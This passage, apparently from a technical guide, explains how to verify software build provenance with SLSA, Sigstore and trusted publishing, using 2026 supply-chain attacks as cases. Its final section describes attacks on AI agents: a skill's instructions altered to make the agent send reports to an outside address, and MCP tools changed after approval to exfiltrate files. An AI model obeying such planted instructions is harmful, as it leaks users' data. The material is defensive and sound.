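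The same idea can help with Python packages. To get an identical tablekit wheel, the company had to use the same release of setuptools as the maintainers, so a back door in that release could have affected both builds. If the company builds tablekit with a different trusted tool and daleq4py finds the two wheels equivalent, the company no longer depends on that release. Dietrich and White point to this advantage of tolerant comparison, but note that the company must then also trust the comparison program.

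Few companies will test their own compilers this way. A company that doesn't should add the compiler to its written list of layers it trusts without checking.

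## Verifying build provenance step by step

A company that wants to rebuild a package often can't find the commit it was built from, as the study by Solarin and colleagues showed. The machine that built the package had that information. If that machine records the commit beside the file's digest and signs the record, the company can link the package to its source without rebuilding it, but it has to trust whoever runs the machine.

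Suppose tablekit's maintainers used to build releases on a laptop and now build them on GitHub's machines with GitHub Actions. They have just released version 2.3, and its wheel has the digest 4d8e. The monitor has read the code in the repository, and the company wants to know whether the wheel was built from that code.

### How the build platform makes a statement

1. **The workflow starts from a commit.** A maintainer merges the release into the main branch. GitHub starts a new virtual machine, which fetches commit 9c41 and follows the instructions in a file called release.yml. That file is in the repository too, so the commit also fixes the build instructions.
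2. **The platform gives the workflow a short-lived identity.** The workflow asks GitHub for a token in a format called OpenID Connect (OIDC). GitHub signs the token, which contains the repository, the workflow file, the branch and the commit.
3. **The build produces the wheel.** A signing tool on the same machine computes the wheel's digest.
4. **The tool signs a statement about the wheel.** It creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a public service for signing software. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to this workflow. The tool signs the statement with the private key and then discards the key.
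5. **Sigstore enters the signature in a public log.** Anyone can search the log, and nobody can alter an old entry without leaving evidence.

PyPI's documentation works through a real example from version 4.0.0 of a demonstration package called sampleproject. The signing certificate was valid for ten minutes from 22:37:07 UTC on 6 November 2024, and the log recorded the signature at 22:37:08. Anyone who stole the key would have had very little time to use it. But the certificate has since expired, so anyone who checks the signature today needs the log's timestamp to confirm that the workflow signed while the certificate was valid.

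The log is a tree of hashes, like the one fs-verity builds for a file, so a verifier can confirm that an entry is in the log without downloading all of it. For sampleproject, twelve hashes were enough to confirm this in a log of about 25 million entries.

The workflow can also use its OIDC identity to publish the package. In *trusted publishing*, the maintainers tell the registry once which repository and workflow may release tablekit. The registry then accepts releases from that workflow without a stored password or token, as npm's *Trusted publishers* explains. The attacker who published the altered version of Cline had stolen a long-lived token, which trusted publishing makes unnecessary. By itself, trusted publishing only helps the registry decide whether to accept an upload. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) describes how Sigstore's certificate lets users check the same identity themselves.

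### What the statement contains

The statement uses a format from in-toto, the framework whose signature envelope the company met when it was hashing files. This is a shortened version for the tablekit wheel, with short names in place of web addresses:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "tablekit-2.3-py3-none-any.whl",
    "digest": {"sha256": "4d8e"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
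  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "GitHub Actions workflow v1",
      "externalParameters": {
        "workflow": {
          "repository": "tablekit/tablekit",
          "ref": "refs/heads/main",
          "path": ".github/workflows/release.yml"
        }
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [{
        "uri": "tablekit/tablekit",
        "digest": {"gitCommit": "9c41"}
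      }]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "GitHub-hosted runner"},
      "metadata": {"invocationId": "run 1187"}
    }
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| \_type | The version of the in-toto format |
| subject | The files that the statement is about, each with a name and a digest |
| predicateType | The kind of claim that follows, here SLSA's format for build provenance |
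| predicate | The claim itself |
| buildDefinition | The inputs to the build |
| buildType | The kind of build, which determines how to interpret the parameters |
| externalParameters | The choices that someone outside the platform made when starting the build: the repository, the branch ("ref") and the workflow file ("path") |
| resolvedDependencies | What the build fetched, including the exact commit |
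| runDetails | Facts about this particular run |
| builder | The platform that ran the build and vouches for the statement |
| metadata | Extra details, here the number of the run, so that people can look up its log |

in-toto defines only the outer part, from "\_type" to "predicateType". Other groups define what goes in the predicate, so the same format can also hold a scanner's report or a monitor's verdict.

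Python packages often come with much less, because PyPI's default attestation has an empty predicate and its signed statement contains only the file's name and digest. The certificate contains the rest, which in the sampleproject example is the repository, the workflow file, the main branch and a commit ID beginning 621e4974. Maintainers can also upload SLSA provenance, and deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* compares the two kinds. A program that looks for the commit only in the statement won't find it for most attested Python packages, so it should also read the certificate.

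### The verifier's procedure

*Build*, part of version 1.2 of the SLSA specification, gives a procedure for checking provenance. Before looking at any package, the company lists the builders it trusts, the key or certificate identity each one signs with, and how far it trusts each one.

SLSA measures this trust in levels. A package at Build Level 1 has provenance, but it may be easy to forge. At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the provenance, so a verifier can detect tampering that happens after the build. At Level 3, the platform also keeps the signing key away from the project's own build steps and prevents one build from interfering with another. The company may trust a platform only to Level 2 even if it claims Level 3.

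For each package, the company then follows these steps:

1. Check the signature on the statement, and check that the signer is on the list of trusted builders.
2. Hash the wheel and look for the same digest under "subject".
3. Check that the predicate is SLSA provenance, and look up the builder's level.
4. Compare the builder, the source repository, the build type and the external parameters with values that the company fixed in advance. Reject the package if any of them differs or if there is a parameter the company doesn't recognise.
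5. If it wants to go further, repeat the procedure for the packages and tools that the build used.

A verifier who stops after the third step, when the cryptographic checks have succeeded, could still accept an attacker's build. The signature shows that GitHub ran the build, but anyone can open a GitHub account, start a build and receive a correctly signed statement from a builder on the company's list. Provenance from an unexpected repository should therefore fail verification even if its signature is valid.

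For tablekit, the company expects a GitHub-hosted machine, the repository tablekit/tablekit, the main branch, the file release.yml and no other parameters. These expectations apply to the name "tablekit" and should stay the same across releases, while each wheel has its own provenance. Some build types include a list of commands in the parameters, and if that list changes with every build, nobody can write down useful expectations. SLSA recommends keeping the commands in a file in the repository, so that the repository is the only parameter to check.

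SLSA describes three ways to choose the expected values. The company can accept the first release it sees and raise an alarm if a later one has different values. This takes almost no work, but if the first release is malicious, the company will expect the attacker's repository from then on. Alternatively, the maintainers can publish the values, as long as they prevent an attacker with one stolen account from changing them, for example by requiring two people to approve every change. The third way is to tie the package's name to its repository. Go does this by naming each package after its repository's location. Python doesn't, so the company has to look up tablekit's repository in a source it trusts and record it.

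The fifth step has to stop somewhere, because every compiler was itself built with a compiler. SLSA also doesn't require the list of dependencies in the provenance to be complete. The company can use a *verification summary attestation*, a signed record that someone has already checked a package. If the company trusts the signer, it doesn't need to repeat the check.

Even Level 3 doesn't protect against a dishonest employee of the build platform. With Kettle, the system that Arko and Asad describe, the company trusts the maker of the processor instead. The build runs in a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, so the platform's staff can't read or change it through software. The processor then signs a report that contains the digest of the provenance document and a measurement of the software that the machine started with. To verify a build, the company checks the report's signature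 and the measurement, then checks that the provenance document's digest matches the one in the report and that the artifact's digest matches the one in the document. Someone with physical access to the processor could still attack it.

### Three bad releases with valid signatures

Suppose that, after the build, someone breaks into a server that holds copies of PyPI packages and replaces the tablekit wheel with a malicious one. The genuine statement is still beside it, has a valid signature and names the right repository. The company hashes the wheel, gets 66f0 instead of 4d8e, and rejects it in the second step.

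An attacker could copy tablekit's repository to an account called tablekit-dev, add a back door and build the wheel with GitHub Actions. The wheel would match its statement. PyPI wouldn't accept this attestation for tablekit, because the maintainers never registered that repository, but the company could still receive the wheel through a download link or a private mirror. The company would then reject it in the fourth step because the repository is wrong.

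The company should make this check even if the attacker hasn't changed any files. An exact copy has the same commit ID, but the copy's owner controls settings outside the commit, such as variables that the build scripts read.

**A file from an unreviewed branch.** An attacker gets write access to the real repository but can't change the main branch without a review, so the attacker creates a new branch, adds a malicious release.yml and runs it. The repository and filename are correct, but the company again rejects the wheel in the fourth step, this time because "ref" contains the wrong branch. *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes real attacks that worked this way.

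| Case | Signature | Digest | Repository | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File replaced after the build | Passes | **Fails** | Passes | Passes |
| File from a copied repository | Passes | Passes | **Fails** | Passes |
| File from an unreviewed branch | Passes | Passes | Passes | **Fails** |

A policy that checks only signatures would accept all three. If it also compared digests, it would still accept the last two.

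An attacker may also leave out the attestation. The company should therefore record which packages normally have one and treat a missing attestation for those packages as a failure.

### Matching the commit to the monitor's verdict

A wheel can pass every step of SLSA's procedure even if no one at the company has read its source. Suppose the monitor read commit 7a02 on Monday. On Tuesday the maintainers merged another change, and the workflow built the release from the resulting commit, 9c41. The builder, repository, branch and workflow are all as expected, but the monitor has not read Tuesday's change.

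The company must then look for an approval of the exact commit listed in the provenance. This only works if the monitor records the repository and full commit ID with each verdict, not just a version number or branch name. If there is no approval for 9c41, the monitor can compare it with 7a02 and read only what changed, which is usually much less than the whole repository.

The build ran release.yml and the build scripts, so the monitor has to read them as well as the Python code. As with pinned files, it should also check them for downloads.

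Checking the commit also catches an attack that checking the branch can miss. Many projects start their releases from a tag, and an attacker with write access may be able to put that tag on any commit. The tag would meet the company's expectations, but the monitor would have no verdict for the commit. SLSA 1.2 has a separate Source Track for how a project controls changes to its code, which can give the company more confidence in a repository but doesn't replace a verdict from its own monitor.

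If the commit matches, the company adds 4d8e to D, as it would after a matching rebuild. It should also record that the evidence was provenance from GitHub, in case it later stops trusting GitHub's builder. The commit recorded in provenance is occasionally wrong, as it was for freezegun 1.5.2.

The monitor can sign its verdict as an attestation with the commit as its subject, so any later change to the verdict would be detectable. The Python Packaging User Guide allows a registry to host attestations from outside auditors as well as from the person who uploaded a file, so monitors at different companies could in principle share their verdicts on public packages.

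### What npm, PyPI and GitHub check

Each registry does part of this work at upload. SLSA recommends checking there because it benefits everyone who uses the registry. But a check at upload can't detect a later break-in at the registry, so users also have to check packages when they download them.

When a workflow uses trusted publishing, npm checks the token against the repository, the workflow's filename and, if the maintainers have chosen one, a GitHub environment. npm has no setting for the branch. Maintainers can partly make up for this by requiring an environment and having GitHub restrict which branches may use it. If one workflow calls another to publish, npm checks the calling workflow's filename.

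npm generates provenance automatically for these releases if the package and its repository are both public. It also requires the repository named in the package to match the one that ran the build, according to npm's *Generating provenance statements*. That prevents mistakes, but it is little use against a copied repository, because the attacker can edit the name in the package. Trusted publishing would stop such an upload, unless the maintainers still allow ordinary tokens and the attacker has stolen one. Maintainers can turn tokens off in the package's settings.

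GitHub, which runs npm, has added a queue in which a release waits until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication (*Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026). Since September, maintainers have also had to wait for a malware scan to finish before approving (*Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm*, 2026). The same update lets a package have several trusted workflows, so a company's expectations may need to include more than one. Around January 2027, tokens that skip two-factor authentication will no longer be able to publish directly.

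npm does less at installation. Version 12, released in July 2026, blocks dependencies' installation scripts by default, along with packages from Git repositories and other web addresses. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) doesn't list a provenance check among the new defaults. Users can run `npm audit signatures` afterwards, but by then the packages are already on the machine.

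This command checks the registry's signature for each package and the package's provenance, if it has any. The signature covers the package's name, version and digest. It shows that the file is the one npm accepted, so a package published with a stolen token will also pass this check. In npm's sample output, all 1,267 packages in a project have valid registry signatures and 74 have valid attestations. npm's *Viewing package provenance* says that missing attestations cause an error, but the sample shows no error for the other 1,193 packages, so a company that requires attestations should count them itself.

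The command also can't check whether the repository is the one the company expects. The company can add the options `--json --include-attestations` to get the complete attestations and compare them with its own list. npm's website shows the source commit and checks that the commit and repository still exist, but readers must judge for themselves whether the repository is the right one.

pnpm, another installer for npm packages, can block a package before installing it. Ledger's *Package attestation*, from a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, describes a setting called "no-downgrade", which rejects a release with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones had. This would help with attestations that suddenly stop appearing, the warning sign that Plate pointed out after the Cline incident.

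At upload, PyPI checks that the workflow in the certificate is one of the project's trusted publishers. For SLSA provenance, it accepts any workflow in the same repository, because projects often build in one workflow and publish from another. PyPI advises users to apply their own policy to these attestations. It recommends existing tools such as pypi-attestations for the cryptographic work, which is easy to get wrong. The company should run such a tool before installing a wheel, rather than assume that pip has done so.

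Python also has a standard lock file, pylock.toml, which can record attestation data beside each package's version and digest. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* argues that this makes an unusual release easier to notice. If tablekit's next update came from a different repository, a reviewer could see the change in the lock file. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* lists noticing a change of publisher and detecting changes to a file after the build as the two main uses of its default attestation.

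GitHub also offers attestations for files outside the package registries, such as programs that people download directly. Users must download the file and its attestation and check them with a separate command. Sigstore's *cosign Verification of npm Provenance, GitHub Artifact Attestations, and Homebrew Provenance* shows how to do this with cosign, a tool that handles all three kinds of attestation. The user supplies the expected identity on the command line, and the check is less strict if that identity is too broad.

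### How many packages have attestations

The company can't use any of this for most packages yet. Solarin and colleagues found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages in the four registries they studied had attestations. RubyGems had only 1,799 packages with them. For Crates.io, the researchers relied on the registry's records of trusted publishing.

At those rates, a project with 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies, the medians for npm, would have attestations for between 3 and 11 of its 161 packages. The number could be higher if widely used packages are more likely to have attestations. For the rest, the monitor has to read the published files or the company has to rebuild them.

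## What build provenance does not show

In 2026 attackers repeatedly published malicious packages with valid provenance. They took control of something that provenance depends on, such as a maintainer's account, the source repository, or the build machine, so they did not need to forge signatures. Which checks still work depends on what the attacker controlled.

### Malicious source in the right repository

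On 4 August 2026, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a caching library that developers download from npm about 127 million times a week. The attacker pushed a worm (malware that spreads by itself) straight to the main branch and made a release, which GitHub Actions built and signed in the usual way. According to a commentary in SC Media by Brad LaPorte, marketing chief of the security company Morphisec, the worm stole publishing tokens from build systems that installed it, then used them to release malicious versions of the token owners' packages. Within hours it had spread to more than 1,280 packages.

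A smaller attack on 9 September shows the steps in more detail. It targeted dforge-mcp, an npm package containing an MCP tool server for AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of an investigation by the security company CloudSEK, an attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The attacker changed three lines so that any push to the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so it could publish without anyone present.

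The first malicious release, 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The next one, 0.2.21, was the latest version for about 36 minutes. It contained a loader, a single line in a 99-kilobyte file, that ultimately gave the attacker a way to run commands on the victim's machine. The loader ran only when someone started the server, so installing the package alone did not affect a machine.

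The attestation for 0.2.21 is still in Sigstore's public log, and it correctly identifies the commit that the attacker made. As CloudSEK points out, provenance shows where a package came from but can't show that the source was trustworthy. npm accepted whatever the repository's workflow published, so anyone who could push to the repository could also publish the package.

If the company had put dforge-mcp 0.2.21 through SLSA's procedure, the package would probably have passed. The signature was valid, the digest matched, and the repository and branch were the usual ones. npm's check of the workflow had succeeded because it looks at the file's name, not its contents. A rebuild would probably have matched too, since the malicious line was in the source. PyPI's new security tab describes a release as having full provenance if every file has at least one attestation (Help Net Security, *PyPI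 makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab*, 2026), so a Python package compromised in a similar way could also get that description.

The company's approval check would have rejected the keyv releases, although LaPorte argues that no check by users can make up for a takeover like this, because everything they can see looks normal afterwards. The company looks for an approval of the exact commit named in the provenance, and the attacker's commit had none because the company's monitor had never read it. The artifact matched its source, but D holds only artifacts that derive from *approved* source, so neither release belonged in it.

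The company would therefore have held back both releases until the monitor had read the changes. For dforge-mcp, a comparison with the last approved commit would have shown one strange line and a rewritten release workflow. The monitor could still have misjudged the changes, especially if the attacker had disguised the code as carefully as the xz attackers did. If the monitor had wrongly approved them, the provenance and the rebuild would only show that the machine was running the approved code.

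Maintainers can detect this kind of attack earlier by setting an alert for any change to what triggers a release workflow, as CloudSEK recommends. At dforge-mcp, that alert would have gone off 14 minutes before the workflow could publish. The alert has to reach someone who is awake and whose account the attacker doesn't control, which is hard for a project with one maintainer to ensure.

SLSA addresses this with its Source Track, which records how a commit entered a repository. In its analysis of another attack, SLSA (2026) explains that these records can show whether branch protection was active, whether the change met the project's review rules and which identities took part. A company could refuse any release whose commit lacks this evidence. That rule might have stopped keyv's release, because the attacker pushed directly to the main branch. It would also exclude many honest projects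 that have nobody to review changes.

### A build from a lookalike repository

LiteLLM was attacked in March 2026, after the Trivy break-in, and then strengthened its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases then went through a private repository and trusted publishing, the project signed its container images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October, in LiteLLM's words, this pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

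Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. The team quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The attacker used that token to steal tokens from two more engineers.

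The attacker then turned to the repository that makes releases, which fetches LiteLLM's code from another repository. The attacker proposed changing it to fetch from a malicious repository instead, but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and push the change.

A release normally also needed approval from the account on the office laptop. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

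Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged* (2026) reports that the build records for the container image listed Berri-AI/litellm as the source. The genuine repository is BerriAI/litellm, without the hyphen. An automated check that required an exact match with the genuine name would have rejected the image, but a person reading the record could easily have missed the difference.

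The same expectation might not have rejected the files on PyPI. PyPI's default attestation identifies the workflow that uploaded a file, and LiteLLM's usual release workflow uploaded the malicious files, so an attestation would have looked normal. The lookalike's name would have appeared only in a record of what the build fetched, and such a record may be incomplete.

PyPI's new security tab also warns users when a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous version. Help Net Security notes that these changes often have innocent causes, such as an organisation changing its name. If the warning is based only on the workflow that uploaded the files, it would have missed this attack, because that workflow's location had not changed.

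Some projects keep their code in one repository and make releases from another. The company needs an expected value for each repository, and it should reject a release if the provenance doesn't identify the repository that supplied the code. It also needs an approved commit from that repository. If neither is available, it can compare the published files with the public source.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, describes such a comparison. The tag for version 1.107.0 was a poor guide because it pointed to a commit whose settings gave the version as 1.108.0. Singh's team at the security company SafeDep compared every file in the source distribution with the repository's history and found a later commit that matched except for five edited files. Four of them had an extra line that clean LiteLLM releases also have. The fifth,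 pyproject.toml, had this line:

```
data = "cook"
```

A line in the source distribution told the build tool to copy a folder called "cook" into the wheels, but the folder itself was missing from the source distribution. That line would have been the only clue for a monitor that read only the source distribution. The wheels contained three extra files, cook.pth, cook.py and sitecustomize.py, that were not in the public repository.

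Python loads such files whenever it starts. If the company had installed this wheel in the environment that runs its sales report, running report.py would have started the malware even though the script doesn't import LiteLLM. A list of the files that the process loaded would have included code from that package.

The attacker also used a stolen account to delete the workflow's records, which left investigators with fewer logs. An attacker can't delete an entry from Sigstore's public log without leaving evidence. So even when provenance doesn't stop an attack, it can help investigators work out which commit and workflow produced the bad files.

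### A source that changes during the release

A release can come from the right repository and still not match the commit in its provenance. Some workflows begin at one commit, write a new version number into the source, save the result as a second commit and build from that. Provenance then usually records the first commit. This happened with freezegun 1.5.2, and Macaron rebuilt the wrong version as a result.

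Solarin and colleagues identified 185 causes of differences between rebuilt packages and the published ones. In 11 of these, the rebuild had used a different commit from the original build. For the Rust package aviut12 0.27.0, the package and its tag pointed to commit 7dcd140, while the registry's trusted-publishing record listed b2d6bc16. In 38 cases, the release process changed the source, which is a related problem because an edit made during a build may never appear in any commit.

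Suppose tablekit's workflow starts from commit 9c41, changes the version number to 2.3 and saves that change as commit c07e. The monitor has approved 9c41, but the wheel is built from c07e. The two commits probably differ by one line, which the monitor can read in seconds. If the workflow doesn't save the edited source, the company has to compare the wheel with 9c41. The monitor has already read release.yml, so it can treat any edits not specified there as new code.

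A monitor should not accept every edit made by a release script without checking it. Some edits, such as replacing a version number, are easy to predict from the script. But a script that downloads a template and copies it into the package could produce almost anything, so the monitor would need the template as well as the script.

Recorded commits also help with rebuilding less than one might expect. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same attested packages in two ways, first using the commit recorded in the provenance and then using a commit that their program guessed from tags, version numbers and dates. The first column of figures below shows how many percentage points the recorded commit added to the share of packages that matched. The second shows how many percentage points higher that share was for attested packages than for packages without attestations when the program guessed the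 commit for both groups.

| Registry | Gain from using the recorded commit | Lead of attested packages when the program guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 0.8 | 18.2 |
| npm | 1.5 | 24.5 |
| PyPI | 3.6 | 39.9 |
| RubyGems | −0.9 | 16.5 |

For npm, about 53% of attested packages matched, compared with 27% of the others. Only 1.5 points of that 26-point difference came from the recorded commit, and the rest came from the way the projects work. Projects that publish attestations probably also tend to tag their releases properly and use standard build commands, so the program could usually guess the right commit. For RubyGems, guessing worked slightly better than using the recorded commit, possibly because some of the recorded commits were wrong.

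These figures are weak evidence of how well provenance protects users from attackers. Guessing the commit works when maintainers have no reason to mislead anyone, but the Trivy attackers moved 76 tags to malicious commits in one evening. A signed record of the commit is much harder to fake than a tag. But adding attestations alone won't make a project much easier to rebuild, because the record may still lack the tool versions and commands needed.

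### A repository name that changes hands

Provenance connects a package file to a repository, and trusted publishing connects the repository to a package name. Until October 2026, npm's trusted publishing had a weakness that could have let attackers publish packages without stealing credentials.

GitHub gives every repository a name, such as tablekit/tablekit, and a permanent number. If someone renames or deletes an account, another person may later be able to register the old name. Adebayo (2026) reports in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* that the company Bloom Security discovered that npm's trusted publishing relied on the name. Bloom called the flaw SlugFest, after "slug", a term for the readable part of a web address.

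Bloom identified more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, with over 10 million downloads in total. These packages are a small part of npm, but Bloom says it stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one. GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

An attacker could exploit this kind of flaw by registering an abandoned name, creating a repository under it and adding a workflow with the filename that npm expects. The resulting provenance would be valid and contain the right repository name, branch and workflow file. It would probably also match the company's fixed expectations, because they too consist of names.

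The company can protect itself by recording the repository's permanent number beside its name. A new repository under the old name would have a different number. GitHub includes the number in the workflow's identity token, and Sigstore copies it into the signing certificate. Matching the commit to the monitor's verdict would also work, because the monitor would not have approved the new owner's code.

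npm's link between packages and workflows had already failed in another way. On 1 June, attackers published more than 30 malicious packages under Red Hat's name from short-lived branches in the genuine repositories. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that npm checked the workflow's filename but accepted it from any branch, so the attackers never had to touch the protected main branch.

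The provenance for the Red Hat packages recorded the throwaway branches, so the company's branch check would have rejected every package. But for SlugFest, a company that compared only names might have found nothing to reject.

### A build that an outsider can influence

TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, had the right repository, branch and workflow in its provenance on 11 May 2026, and the packages were still malicious. SLSA describes the attack in three steps:

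1. The attacker made a copy of the repository, added malicious code and proposed merging it into the original. A badly configured workflow ran this code with the original repository's permissions, before anyone had accepted it.
2. The code put malicious files into a cache, a store of downloaded packages that other workflows in the repository also used.
3. The genuine release workflow later loaded files from this cache. The malicious code searched the build machine's memory for the workflow's identity token and used it to publish to npm.

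The attacker published 84 malicious package files across 42 packages. The malicious code came from the cache, so the attestations presumably also recorded a genuine commit. A monitor could have read and approved every line of that commit, and the company's check for an approved commit would then have passed too.

The company could have exposed the attack by building the same commit on a separate machine with a clean cache, because the resulting package would have been different. SLSA also suggests getting packages from independent rebuilders, who build from the same source on their own machines and publish the results. That would have kept the poisoned cache out of the build, but the company would have had to trust the rebuilder.

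The workflow's records also showed that both runs that published malicious packages had failed, because a test step found a problem after the attacker's code had taken the token. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published by failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes. Standard tools for verifying provenance don't check whether a run succeeded.

SLSA puts npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2 and disputes some news reports that the packages had Level 3 provenance. Level 2 doesn't require the platform to isolate builds from one another. A platform that met Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning.

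Projects on GitHub can get closer to Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that they don't control. The company then has to trust whoever controls that workflow. The company should also check the level on its own list of trusted builders, because two projects that build on GitHub's machines may have different protections.

Even Level 2 helps against simpler attacks. Someone who registers an imitation package can't produce provenance from the genuine repository without gaining some control over that repository or its builds.

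### Builds inside protected hardware

Even at Level 3, the company has to trust the people who run the build platform. Attested builds, such as those made with Kettle, reduce the need for that trust by running inside a protected virtual machine and having the processor sign the evidence.

Arko and Asad describe an earlier design by Hugenroth, Lins, Mayrhofer and Beresford, which works as follows:

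1. The processor starts a protected virtual machine and records a digest of the software in it, called the launch measurement. This software includes a small program called the Enclave Client.
2. The Enclave Client hashes the source code before the build begins.
3. It runs the build in a sandbox, a restricted area inside the virtual machine.
4. It hashes the finished artifact.
5. It asks the processor to sign a report containing the launch measurement and the digests of the source and the artifact.

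The company can check this report without repeating the build. It verifies the signature, confirms that the launch measurement belongs to a genuine Enclave Client, and checks that one digest matches the source it approved and the other matches the file it received.

The hardware protects the Enclave Client from the host machine, and the sandbox protects it from the project's build scripts, which can run any code. The sandbox matters because the malicious code in the TanStack attack ran inside the build.

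Kettle uses the same kind of protected virtual machine, but Arko and Asad list an inner sandbox as a long-term goal. Kettle may therefore offer less protection against a malicious build script than against a malicious administrator. Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which makes Kettle, so their paper describes their employer's product.

With Kettle, the company no longer has to trust the host's operating system, other customers on the same machine, or the services that store and deliver the finished file. It also doesn't have to trust the platform's staff, as long as they can reach the machine only through software. It still has to trust the processor's maker (AMD or Intel), the firmware that protects the virtual machine, and the cryptography. It also has to trust the source repository and package registries to identify what they supply, but not to guarantee that the code is safe.

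Kettle does not protect against physical attacks. Someone with physical access to the machine could tap the connection between the processor and its memory, deliberately cause faults or open the chip. Arko and Asad exclude these attacks because they require special equipment and possession of the running machine. Excluding them is reasonable if the attacker is an employee with a stolen administrator password. But the operator that the company wants to stop trusting usually possesses the machine, so a determined operator remains a risk.

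The company also needs to know which launch measurement to expect. If it accepts the value the platform publishes, it is trusting the platform again. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first Enclave Client image but leave that for later. Kettle's developers publish a recipe for their virtual machine, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the measurement. The company can then carefully rebuild the build system once instead of rebuilding every package.

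Protected hardware would not have helped with keyv or dforge-mcp, because it would have recorded the attacker's commit as accurately as GitHub did. In the LiteLLM attack, a protected build that recorded the repository it fetched from would have given the company more reliable evidence of the lookalike repository, but someone would still have had to compare that repository's name with the genuine one.

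### What GitHub and npm changed in 2026

*Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* (Ose and Steindler, 2026) says that GitHub designed its 2026 changes to disrupt attack techniques and limit their impact. Several of these changes make it harder to publish or run a malicious package, but they don't change what provenance proves.

| Change | Limit it addresses | What can still go wrong |
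|---|---|---|
| npm's approval queue for releases | Control of the repository is no longer enough to publish | The maintainer may approve the release without reading it |
| The malware scan before approval | Accurate provenance can accompany malicious source | The scanner may not recognise new malware |
| npm 12's default block on installation scripts | The same limit, by reducing the damage | Malicious code can run when someone starts the program |
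| GitHub fixed the repository-name flaw on 2 October | A new owner could take over a trusted name | An attacker can still take over the genuine repository |

The approval queue would probably have made the dforge-mcp attack harder. The attacker rewrote the workflow to publish unattended, and a queue would have required someone to complete a second login step at npm. The queue only helps if that step is kept separate from the GitHub account. An attacker who has infected the maintainer's computer may be able to get past the queue by waiting for the maintainer to log in.

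npm 12 blocks installation scripts by default. This should have stopped the keyv worm from running during installation, because the worm started from such a script. It would not have stopped the dforge-mcp loader, which ran only when someone started the server.

None of the changes in the table deals with a workflow that edits its source after the recorded commit, or with a poisoned cache like the one at TanStack. To detect those, the company still has to compare the package with the approved source or rebuild it on a separate machine.

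## Checking AI agents' tools and evaluated models

Besides the packages it installs for its script, the agent may use other material from outside. It may load *skills*, which are folders of instructions, scripts and other resources for a certain kind of task, and it may call tools that someone else's server provides. Some of this material is ordinary text that the processor never runs, but the monitor has to cover it too because the agent reads it and acts on it.

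### Skills

Suppose the company gives its agent a skill for sales reports. Its folder contains a page of instructions, a script that draws charts and a cover page template. If someone adds a sentence to the instructions telling the agent to send each report to an outside address, the agent may do so, although no code has changed. A scanner that reads only the scripts would miss the change.

Reading the scripts may not be enough either. Liao, Qin and colleagues show in *PyCache Trap* (2026) that scanners that read a skill's visible source approved packages that ran other code. Comparison with a trusted recompilation of that source exposed all 100 test packages.

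The company can treat a skill like any other folder by pinning a manifest of every file, including the instructions and the template, and discarding any compiled files that came with the skill. If the publisher changes any file, the agent can't load the new version until the monitor has read the changes.

### Tools that change after approval

An MCP tool server publishes a definition of each tool, with a name, a description that tells the agent what the tool does, and a schema that lists the arguments it accepts. Once the user approves the tool, the agent can call it. The server can publish a different definition later, even mid-session.

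Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0" keeps its name and version after approval but begins to search the user's documents for financial files and upload them. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, adds that the attacker can leave the tool's interface alone and change the server's code, its dependencies or the address it runs at. MCP has no built-in way to tie a tool's definition to a digest.

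Honest developers also expand what their tools can do. Desktop Commander lets an agent run commands on a computer. In version 0.1.34, its main tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a "shell" argument, which selects the program that interprets the command. A company whose rules about safe commands were written for one interpreter could no longer rely on them, because the agent could now pick another.

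*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared 604 installed releases of 39 public tool servers, each with the release before it, and found 1,197 changes to the schemas of existing tools. After 580 of these changes, every old call still worked, so a developer would call them compatible. But 412 of those 580 allowed some value that the old schema had not, and at least 76 added or widened an argument that could change what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. Most of these came from a few servers, so the figures don't give a rate for tool servers in general.

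The researchers also examined eight products that connect agents to tools or scan those tools. They could determine the behaviour of six, none of which asked the user to reapprove a widened tool. VS Code, for instance, ties the approval to an identifier made from the tool's name, so the approval still applies after the change. An older version of the scanner mcp-scan pinned tools, but it hashed only the description and gave no warning when the schema changed.

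Asking again at every change could produce a lot of questions. Ameur and colleagues counted how many each rule would have caused for existing tools in their sample:

| When to ask again | Questions | What the rule lets through |
|---|---|---|
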